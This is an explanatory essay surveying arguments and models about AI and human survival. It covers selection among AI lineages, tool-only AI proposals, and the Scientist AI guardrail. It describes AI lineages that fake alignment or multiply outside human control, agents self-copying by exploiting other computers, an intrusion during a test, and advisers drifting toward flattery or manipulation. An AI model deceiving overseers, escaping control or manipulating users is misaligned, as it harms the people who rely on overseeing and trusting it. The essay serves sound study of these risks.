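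Others suggested more reasons an AI might keep people around. One was that machines may not be capable of true creativity. Another was that a superintelligence might study human history closely to learn how intelligent life develops before meeting any elsewhere in the universe. That might be a reason to keep records, or a few human subjects, but it isn't much of a reason to keep eight billion people living as they please.

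Sotala set aside the argument that AI would gain more from trading with people than from destroying them, because people needn't be irreplaceable to be worth trading with. The published survey does cover this argument, which relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. For example, an AI might be able to make ten circuit boards or lay ten cables in an hour, while a person can make one board or lay five cables. In the time it takes each of them to lay five cables, the AI could make five boards, but the person could make only one. If the AI gives the person three boards for laying five cables, both gain.

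Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reply in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that gains from trade don't guarantee anyone a living. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer paid for their feed. In the example, the person's hour of work saves the AI five boards. If the land and energy that support the person for that hour could produce six boards, an AI free to take those resources would do better without the person. Trade therefore protects people only while something, such as enforceable property rights, stops the AI from taking what they have.

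The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave two reasons of his own in an interview. First, it is very hard to get rid of every dependence, which is close to Lee's point about scattered jobs. Second, people are a kind of backup. If all the machines disappeared, people would eventually build advanced AI again, because it is in their nature. Vinge was fairly hopeful about recovery from disasters in general. In *Vernor Vinge Is Optimistic About* (2012), he says that ruined cities would be richer sources of most minerals than natural ores have been, though not of fossil fuels.

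The argument that an AI would keep people as a backup, to rebuild it after a disaster, is better than most of the others because people and machines fail in different ways. A solar storm that wrecked electronics everywhere would leave human bodies unharmed. But a backup population wouldn't need to be large or free, so this is at most a reason to keep some people alive. The survivors might also take centuries to rebuild, and they would have no particular reason to give the new AI the old one's goals. An AI that cared about its goals would probably prefer to keep a spare copy of itself in a shielded bunker.

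Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject all arguments that an AI would keep people around because they are useful in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people are useful for many things, but argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient way to get any of them. For example, a team of a human and a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many kinds of AI mind, which would differ more than people do and use less energy. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people start from a future they would like and then invent reasons for an AI to want it.

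This is a strong reply to claims such as Gregory Stock's, in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, that AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful. People who are useful today may not be the best option later. But chess is a poor model for upkeep, since a chess program doesn't have to mine the quartz needed to make its hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares are also writing about a superintelligence that can already do whatever people do, and an AI that still needed human repair crews would be in a different position. Cotra argues that such an AI would destroy itself if it killed everyone. It would have a reason to keep at least its workers alive until robots could replace them, which might take less than ten years on Cotra's forecast and several decades on Lee's.

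## A population model of AI after human control ends

Cotra's argument that an AI would keep its repair crews alive assumes that the AI plans ahead. But helpful or harmful behaviour could also spread through a population of AI systems without planning, if systems that behave that way leave more copies.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection will favour selfish AIs, which pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He reasoned that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because companies and governments compete, copy whatever works and let safety measures slip, and that such selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

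For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes do better. Other companies then have to copy it or fall behind. This can happen without anyone designing a selfish AI, and one careful developer can't prevent it. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to become very short, perhaps minutes, so selection wouldn't need thousands of years to have an effect.

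The example depends on what happens to companies whose AIs break the law. If the fines are large and the police are competent, the law-abiding AI wins. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry makes this point more broadly by comparing AI to dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. If people choose AI systems for being helpful, even fierce competition needn't make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with Hendrycks only about AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

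*Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also think the ecosystem scenario may be close, since AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they acknowledge that this copying isn't yet a result of evolution. Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) adds that regulators can't do much with the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

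Boudry and Hendrycks disagree mainly about how long people will keep controlling which AI systems multiply, as breeders do. Lo and Zhao study what selection would favour if people stopped controlling this but kept helping some of the systems.

### Instances, lineages and shocks

The individual in the population model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is a group of instances that share a way of behaving and pass it on, such as a family of models with the same training recipe. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. If a cycle takes three months to a year, one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

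In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction of its earnings, *c*, on providing a service to people, such as public-health work. The aligned share is the fraction of a lineage's instances that are aligned. These labels describe only how an AI behaves, not what it wants.

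If nothing else happened, self-directed lineages would take over. Aligned instances might make people healthier and better at maintaining computers, but every lineage would benefit from the better maintenance, while only the aligned ones would spend resources on helping people. Samuel Butler's hope that machines would be kind to the people they need doesn't account for this.

Shocks can change the outcome. Each AI generation has a probability *p* of an event that hits all instances at once, such as a hardware shortage or a failure of shared infrastructure. Afterwards, instances multiply only if something restores them. The lineage may have some capacity to restore itself, and people may help. People try to help the instances that have helped them, with targeting accuracy *s*. An aligned instance receives human help with probability *s*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If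 *s* is one half, people are helping at random.

Aligned behaviour then works like an insurance premium. Suppose that shocks have a probability of 0.02, aligned behaviour costs 10% of earnings, people target perfectly and AI can't repair itself. Three lineages start at the same size, and one shock occurs in 50 generations:

- The fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock, then dies out.
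- The fully aligned lineage gets help for every instance in the shock, but grows by 10% less than it could in each of the other 49 generations.
- A lineage with one aligned instance in five gives up only 2% in each normal generation. It loses four-fifths of its instances in the shock, yet finishes about 13 times as large as the fully aligned lineage.

Growth compounds, so a small saving in nearly every generation can outweigh a large loss in one. But no saving can make up for losing everything, so selection in this model doesn't favour complete self-direction.

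### The share of aligned behaviour that selection favours

If human help comes only after shocks, and people target better than chance, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has this aligned share:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Here h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and h_H is the capacity of human help, both measured in new instances per instance. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

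The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises as shocks become more common and falls as aligned behaviour becomes more burdensome. The second term subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, because an instance that gets help anyway has less reason to behave in an aligned way. The third subtracts the effect of self-repair, which protects an instance however it behaves.

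With a shock probability of 0.02, a cost of 0.10 and perfect targeting, the second term is zero. If AI can't repair itself, the aligned share is 0.02/0.10, or 0.20. If its capacity for self-repair is a tenth of human capacity, the share is 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The share reaches zero when self-repair is about 0.204 of human capacity (0.20/0.98). Less accurate targeting makes it fall sooner:

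| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So an AI population could lose its evolutionary reason to help people long before it could do without them. With a fifth of human repair capacity, it would still be far from the self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee debated. It would recover much better with human help, but the extra help it got in return for helping people would no longer make up for what it gave up to help them.

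The outlook is much better if people also reward aligned instances in normal times, with money, data or hardware. Selection favours complete alignment whenever (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*, where *B* is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield. If *c* is 10%, the reward must be at least 10% with perfect targeting, or 12.5% with 90% accuracy. Self-repair then makes no difference, because aligned instances do at least as well as the others in every generation. Regular rewards for good behaviour are therefore a more robust incentive than rescue after disasters, provided that people still control something AI systems need to multiply.

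### Two ways that dependence can erode

Lo and Zhao next let a lineage spend part of its earnings on its own repair capacity, as a second way to protect itself besides aligned behaviour. With perfect targeting and human help worth one new instance per instance, every 0.1 of earnings spent on aligned behaviour brings one extra instance after a shock, or ten per unit spent. Selection favours aligned behaviour if a unit spent on self-repair brings nine extra instances, but favours self-repair alone if it brings eleven.

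The aligned share therefore drops to zero at once, rather than shrinking gradually as in the table, when self-repair gives a lineage more protection for the same resources than aligned behaviour does. Lineages still put resources into protection, but people no longer benefit. Better human help and more accurate targeting both delay the switch because they increase the protection a lineage gets from aligned behaviour.

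AI can also become less dependent on people just by becoming more numerous. Suppose people can supply only a fixed total amount of repair, and self-repair starts at 2% of the human help available per instance. With the same numbers as before, the favoured aligned share is about 18%. If the AI population grows tenfold, each instance can expect only a tenth as much human help, so self-repair equals 20% of that help and the aligned share falls to 0.4%. This happens even though AI technology hasn't improved and people target their help as well as before.

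This loss is permanent if a self-directed population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, shocks keep reducing its numbers, human help per instance rises again, and aligned behaviour can return.

Dilution threatens the incentive mainly where repair is physical, because a technician can replace only one failed chip at a time, while a software patch works for every instance that needs it. Lo and Zhao assume the first kind of repair in this part of their paper and the second in a later part. A real AI population would need both.

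### Why people might stop targeting

Somebody has to check how AI systems behave and send help to the right ones, which takes time and money. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, those who don't check benefit without spending either. In the model, they have slightly more descendants than those who do, so eventually nobody checks.

People who target may receive some benefits that others don't. Targeting can then survive, but only if enough people already do it. With the same shock probability and cost, and no self-repair, selection doesn't favour any aligned behaviour until overall accuracy exceeds about 85.5%. If people who target never make mistakes and everyone else helps at random, at least 71% of people have to target (0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.855). Below that level, they spend effort on checks that have no effect on AI behaviour, so their numbers fall further. Well above it,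 AI behaves better, the private benefit grows, and targeting can spread to everyone.

This is the least realistic part of the model. It treats careful checking as a trait that parents pass to their children, whereas people can change their habits within a year. They can also deal with free riders in ways the model leaves out, such as having a government fund inspectors through taxes so that everyone pays.

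The problem is real, though, and it is worse for some behaviours than others. A company that buys an AI accounting system gets most of the benefit of choosing one that adds up correctly, but hardly any of the benefit of choosing one that doesn't post false reviews online. Ordinary buyers will therefore probably reward an AI for serving them well, but not for treating strangers well.

### When some alignment isn't enough

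Selection can favour some aligned behaviour and still leave the human population shrinking. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they can get, the aligned share that people need is:

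required share = harm per unit of self-directed activity ÷ (benefit per unit of aligned activity + that harm)

If aligned activity does as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm, the required share is one half, so the 20% in the earlier example would be far too little. For 20% to be enough, aligned activity would have to do four times as much good as the same amount of self-directed activity does harm.

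When the share is too low, the outcome depends on whether AI can recover from shocks alone. If it can, and it outgrows the human population without human help, the number of people in the model eventually falls to zero. If it can't repair itself at all, a shrinking human population does less repair work, and each shock destroys more of the AI population. The AI's influence then fades, and the human population recovers. So AI that depends completely on people can't drive them extinct in this model, even if it harms them on balance.

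In the cases in between, the outcome can depend on chance. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could do more repair work, which raised the favoured aligned share and in turn helped the human population grow. AI was also becoming more abundant, so the aligned share had to reach 32% before AI did too much harm. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred, and the share passed 32% within ten human generations in 52% of them.

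In one of the two runs shown in detail, five shocks struck the AI population during the first human generation. These early shocks gave people time to build up their side of the relationship, and the human population went on to grow without limit. In the other run, only one shock struck in that period, and the human population declined towards zero.

### While people still control replication

Today people can more directly influence which AI systems multiply, by refusing to deploy or fund the ones they dislike. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces the number of new instances a system can produce if people judge it to be self-directed.

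They compare four kinds of lineage. The first is openly self-directed. The second complies, at a cost of 10% of its growth. The third stays self-directed but spends 15% on appearing aligned, and the fourth spends 20% on multiplying outside the channels people control. People misjudge the first two kinds one time in ten. The figures below are fractions of the growth that an unpenalised self-directed lineage would achieve:

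| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Only appears aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty isn't worth avoiding. Under a harsher one, compliant instances that people penalize by mistake lose so much that instances that convincingly fake compliance do better.

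The upper limit exists because people misjudge some instances, both compliant and self-directed. Without those errors, compliance would win at any penalty above 10%. Better tests therefore help more than harsher penalties, at least once the penalties are strong enough to matter. If the tests are poor, people could end their control when the population only appears aligned.

### After the end of human control over replication

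Suppose control has worked, and most AI systems really are aligned when it ends. What happens next depends on how people distribute their help.

In Lo and Zhao's starkest example, people help at random, shocks are rare and a human generation contains 50 AI generations. Aligned behaviour shrinks a fully aligned lineage by 5% per AI generation relative to a fully self-directed one. After 50 generations, the aligned lineage has 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, of its original relative size.

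That figure is a ratio between two lineages, so the effect on the whole population depends on where it starts. If there are 99 aligned instances for every self-directed one when human control ends, there are still about 7.6 after one human generation, but self-directed instances become the majority before the end of the second. The pace also depends heavily on the length of the cycle. Over one human generation, the aligned lineage keeps 28% of its relative size if there are 25 AI generations, and 0.2% if there are 120.

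Simulations in an appendix show a much slower change. They begin with 101 kinds of lineage, with aligned shares from 0 to 100%. For 40 AI generations, a 30% penalty and a 10% reward favour the more aligned ones. Both disappear when control ends, but people keep targeting their help after shocks. Lo and Zhao tried three combinations of shock probability, cost and accuracy, which favour long-run aligned shares of 48%, 38% and 20%.

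During the first human generation after human control ended, the average aligned share was still at least 87% in all three cases. The share took a median of between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come within five percentage points of its long-run value. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is about 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries.

The two results differ partly because people still reward aligned behaviour in the simulations, so a lineage gains less by losing some of it. The lineages that selection favours in the long run are also rare at first, because 40 generations of control have selected against them. As the population approaches the favoured share, the remaining lineages grow at nearly the same rate, so the change slows near the end.

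A slow change gives people time to improve their targeting, but it could also mislead them. Someone who measured an aligned share of 87% a few years after control ended might conclude that alignment had lasted. In one of the three cases, though, the share would eventually settle at 20%, below the required share of one-third that Lo and Zhao use in that example.

The estimate of centuries could also be too high, because the population in this model changes only when one lineage outgrows another. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a related model in which people decide which AI systems get computing power, while the programs determine what their descendants are like. Programs that redesign their successors could change without a rare lineage first becoming common.

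### How much depends on the assumptions

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and most of the values the thresholds depend on are unknown. They have no record of events that match the model's definition of a shock, so they can't estimate how often shocks happen. In one test they drew 400,000 combinations of values from wide ranges, with no rewards in normal times and no self-repair. The favoured aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of them. With more favourable ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the required share, the figure rose to 99.7%. Neither figure is a probability that people will survive. The exercise is more useful for comparing remedies. With the original ranges, adding a reward worth 20% of normal yield raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%.

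The model also assumes that instances in a lineage act independently, so that some can be aligned while others aren't, but copies that share weights may well act alike. If all instances did the same thing in each generation, keeping a fifth of them aligned couldn't reduce a lineage's risk from shocks, and selection would favour either complete alignment or none. With a shock probability of 0.02, a cost of 0.10 and perfect targeting, Lo and Zhao's formula for this case favours complete alignment only while self-repair is below about 0.6% of human capacity. When instances act independently, some alignment survives with self-repair up to 20.4% of human capacity. Real systems are probably somewhere in between. For example, in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, more than half of the agents took part, but not all.

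The model also assumes that self-directed activity harms people, which seems harder to defend. An instance is self-directed if it reinvests everything it earns, but revenue usually comes from customers who want what they are paying for. A translation system that spent its whole income on more copies of itself would count as self-directed, though most of its users would be better off. The model is too pessimistic where payment reflects real benefits. It fits better where an AI earns money by deceiving its customers or harming other people, or where its customers are mostly other AI systems.

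Lo and Zhao also leave out the companies that develop and deploy AI, which now do most of the selecting. The AI systems in their model don't plan. A system that understood the selection process might behave well while people were watching, or try to influence the people who judge it. The model includes lineages that only appear aligned, but none that change their behaviour when they notice that human control has ended.

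Despite these weaknesses, the model counters an important point in Hendrycks's argument. Selection among AI systems needn't favour selfishness, because it depends on what people reward and on how much AI still needs from them. The model's result is close to Boudry's view while people are in control and closer to Hendrycks's after they lose control.

### A model in which both sides benefit

In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species, such as the one between the clover and the bumblebee in Butler's treatise. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) models the relationship between people and AI as mutualism. In the model, each side supplies something the other needs, conflict does harm, and governance stabilises the relationship. The relationship has physical, psychological and social layers, which influence one another.

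Chakraborty proves that, under certain conditions, the system has a single balance point and settles there from any starting position. In the simulations, people and AI coexist well under moderate governance, with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance can let one side dominate, lock both into a relationship that brings little benefit, or suppress development.

Lo and Zhao also find that control can be too weak or too strong, but for a different reason. Their upper limit exists because harsh penalties combined with faulty tests reward deception. They also ask whether the behaviour that keeps a relationship stable will itself survive, which a proof of stability doesn't settle. A system may return reliably to a good balance as long as somebody maintains the governance. If the people who provide careful governance lose more than they gain from it, they may stop, and the proof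 would no longer apply. Chakraborty's model is therefore better as an account of what a good relationship might look like than as evidence that one would last.

### Could people and AI become one evolutionary unit?

In Lo and Zhao's model, people and AI always remain separate populations. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) raise the possibility that the two might merge. Separate organisms have merged before. The complex cells of plants and animals came from two kinds of microbe that once reproduced separately and now reproduce together.

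*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) explains that such a merger would require the combination of person and AI to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, so that selection could act on the pair. Relying heavily on AI would not be enough. Current language models don't meet the requirement. Developers retrain and update them, and they may change the conditions in which people evolve, but a person and a chatbot don't together produce another such pair.

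In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) suggested that the missing step would be technically easy. Algorithms from the parents' AI devices could be copied to a device assigned to their child. Families whose combinations of people and AI did well would then produce more such combinations.

The speed of AI development is a problem for this idea. If 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation, a child's inherited model would be far out of date before the child had children. Families would have to pass on something more durable, such as accumulated data or settings, that could be carried from one model to the next. Selection could act on this inheritance only if it affected how many children people had.

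Rainey's example of a business avoids most of these difficulties. Companies compete, but they don't normally reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar company. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that produced the most successors, and the staff might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines. This could happen within years and wouldn't require people's children to inherit anything.

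A merger wouldn't guarantee people an equal position. One of the microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people, even though they created AI, could end up like the mitochondria, essential to the combination but not in control of it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn of a major evolutionary transition, but not of a merger. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry says that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". The three recommend complete, centralised human control over how AI systems reproduce. Lo and Zhao's results suggest that such control would need very good tests, because strict control with poor tests favours systems that only look safe.

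In a merged human–AI unit, the AI couldn't develop without people and wouldn't be separate from them in evolutionary terms, so both of the ideas that people often conflate would be wrong about it. That wouldn't make the human and the AI a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to count as a cognitive individual.

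## The proposal to build AI only as a tool

The AI systems in Lo and Zhao's population model earn money, multiply and sometimes escape human control. A program that only answered questions would do none of this by itself, because a person would have to act on each answer. Some researchers have proposed building even very advanced AI this way. They turn the decoupling view into a design rule that AI should remain a tool people consult, while people set the goals and decide whether to act.

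The tool-only rule restricts what an AI does in the world, but not how much engineering it takes over. A tool could design its own successor and hand the plans to a person.

### Karnofsky's map program

The best-known argument for the rule is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities, and wrote the piece to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity focused on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. The institute expected such an AI to pursue some goal with overwhelming power, so it wanted to work out in advance how to give the AI a goal that suited people. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster under that plan above 90%, even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the design, because the plan depended entirely on a theory that nobody could test first.

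He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, and his example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. The program doesn't drive the car, and it has nothing to gain by tricking the driver.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some good alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky also distinguished a tool from an AI that has goals and that its makers keep confined. He argued that a tool doesn't need to be confined because it isn't trying to achieve anything.

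Some of Karnofsky's critics expected advanced AI to emerge by rewriting its own code, which they thought would make it an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could let it skip particular approvals once experience had shown they were unnecessary. This advice is sensible, but following it could gradually turn a tool into an agent, because each approval that people drop lets the program take one more action alone.

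A third group expected people to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so security measures would be needed to stop them. He was defending tools as the better choice, but he in effect conceded that building AI as a tool can't protect anyone from people who build agents.

### Why good advice is hard to specify

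Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He allowed that a tool might be the right design but denied that it was obviously safe. The proposal left four things unexplained: how the program would understand what the user wanted, predict consequences, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain that plan. An agent also needs to do the first three, so most of the safety problems would remain.

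An AI's recommendations can be hard to explain. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn, its full reason may be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to follow the reasoning. They could still test the protein in a laboratory, as they do with drugs whose workings they don't understand. But some plans, such as releasing a new organism into the wild, allow only one trial.

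Designers might respond by rewarding clear explanations, but this creates new problems. If they score the program on how well things turn out, a false explanation that leads the user to a good result scores highly. If they score it on whether the user ends up with accurate beliefs, the program can succeed by making its predictions come true. Yudkowsky adapts an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient is certain to die. The patient then despairs and dies, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

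Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software works as a tool. Computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the user's approval. He argued that programs that act without consulting people far outnumber those that do consult them, but that people overlook them.

Even a program that only gives advice can have large effects if enough people follow it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes this point about map programs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, citing Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. With 2,000 drivers on each route, the trip takes 20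 + 45 = 65 minutes.

A map program now shows everyone a side street that connects the two narrow roads in almost no time. All 4,000 drivers take both narrow roads, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can save time by switching back, because a narrow road followed by a wide one would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The program gave each driver correct advice, and each driver was free to refuse it. Requiring human approval can let a person stop an action they dislike, but it doesn't stop harm that appears only when many people approve the same thing.

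### Pressure to let the program act

Gwern's main argument is that AI tools won't last, because agents will earn more and learn better. The economic reason is partly that customers want results. A traveller, for example, wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a substitute. People are also slow, so human approval holds back a share-trading system, and human review holds back automated research. As programs improve, people cause a larger share of the delays and mistakes. Gwern grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure to adopt agents to continue.

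A less familiar argument is that a program that chooses its own data can learn from much less of it. Suppose a program has to find the lowest toxic dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start in the middle, discard half the remaining doses each time, and finish in 10 tests. If somebody has to choose all the tests in advance, they need 1,023 to be certain of finding the answer.

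This doesn't by itself rule out a tool. The program could recommend each dose and a technician could run the test, which would require only 10 approvals. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, so no person could have approved every move, but it played them inside a computer, where a bad move harmed nobody. A developer could let a system act freely in a simulation and then use it only for advice. Learning therefore counts against tools mainly when the system has to learn from the real world and a person would slow it down, which is again an economic argument.

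Gwern also offers a proof that an agent can always match a tool, because an agent can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so it gives us reason to expect agents but not to want them.

A tool might recommend that its owner use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources, which include the AI itself. If a shopkeeper asks for the cheapest way to answer 10,000 letters, the program could reasonably advise letting it answer them. It could give that advice without any desire for freedom, because the advice may well be correct.

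Karnofsky later lost much of his confidence in the proposal. He announced the change in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. A longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. Progress in reinforcement learning had persuaded him that an effective agent might be easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had also expected that people would be able to see how a program reached its answer, but neural networks seemed to make this extremely hard. He still thought tools had some potential.

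In 2012 he wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, which *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* treats as a prediction to check. The prediction was partly right for a while. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts, early language models could answer a prompt but couldn't carry out complex tasks. Companies wanted agents, so they added training in which models practised coding, hacking and playing games. Language models acquired a great deal of ability from fixed text before they became agents, which we wouldn't expect from Gwern's argument about learning, though his argument about economics has held up better.

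*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers can't keep AI docile just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. If so, withholding permission to act would stop the system from doing things directly, but the system giving the advice could still have aims.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could automate almost every human task without one general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. A translation system may need to know a lot about medicine to translate a medical textbook, but it can use that knowledge without doing anything except translate.

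One of the AI services would be developing new services. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any single system improving itself or deciding what the research was for. People would guide and monitor the work without taking part in its fastest cycles. AI would mostly stop needing human designers but would still get its purposes from people, so people could automate much of the work and still treat AI as a tool.

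Drexler also responds to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation by proposing to change what the adviser optimises. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client follows it. A frank description persuades four clients in ten, while a flattering one persuades nine in ten. An adviser scored on average results gets 4 points for frankness and 9 for flattery, so training would favour flattery. An adviser scored on what the plan would achieve if the client followed it gets 10 either way. This removes one incentive to manipulate, but the scoring still requires an accurate estimate of how good the plan is.

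Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages, because a business that sells advice makes money when clients like the advice. He also warns that AI services could help criminals, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. He says researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler says he takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important.

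One difficulty for the services model is that somebody has to connect the services. A flight search, a hotel search and a payment system each have a limited task, but a program that uses all three to arrange a holiday is an agent. Customers would probably pay for that program. Developers have also found it useful to train one model on many subjects rather than build a separate system for each job. Drexler's model can include such agents as products, but then its safety depends on how tightly people limit them.

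### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, proposed a related system called "Scientist AI", which would try to explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories that might account for the data and assign each a probability, and another would use the theories to answer questions. He proposed this because he was worried that current training, which rewards models for imitating or pleasing people, could also teach them to deceive people or protect themselves.

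For a patient's cough, for example, the proposed AI might give a 70% probability to a virus, 25% to an allergy and 5% to something rarer. A model trained to imitate people would give the answer a doctor was likely to write, and one trained to please them might give the answer the patient hoped for.

Bengio suggested using the system to speed up science, to study how to build safer AI, and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high.

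The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If the guardrail allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, and an agent takes 10,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Keeping the total risk near 1% means limiting the risk of each action to about one in a million. The system would therefore need reliable estimates of the probability of very rare events, including kinds of harm that nobody has seen before.

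Several objections to Karnofsky's tool apply here too. Forecasts can change events, as when a prediction that a bank will fail causes its customers to withdraw their money. A good scientist also needs experiments, so either people run them or the system begins to act. And a short program could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which step was most likely to achieve a goal, then taking that step.

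That last objection may be too broad. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* grants that people could probably turn almost any kind of safe AI into dangerous agents, and concludes that this is hardly a reason to abandon one line of research. The Scientist AI would still be useful to a developer who wanted safety. But using it as a guardrail means accepting that companies will build agents, and it protects only against agents whose owners install and obey it.

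### Harari and Margaryan on the word "tool"

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that this way of talking is mistaken and increasingly common. She wants people to treat AI as an advanced tool that serves human purposes under firm human control.

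Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, which she says machines can't currently do. She argues that describing a machine as having agency takes agency away from human beings and appears to give it to the machine, but really gives it to those who design and control the machine. She also objects to talk of "collaboration" with AI, because she thinks collaborators should be capable of comparable moral responsibility.

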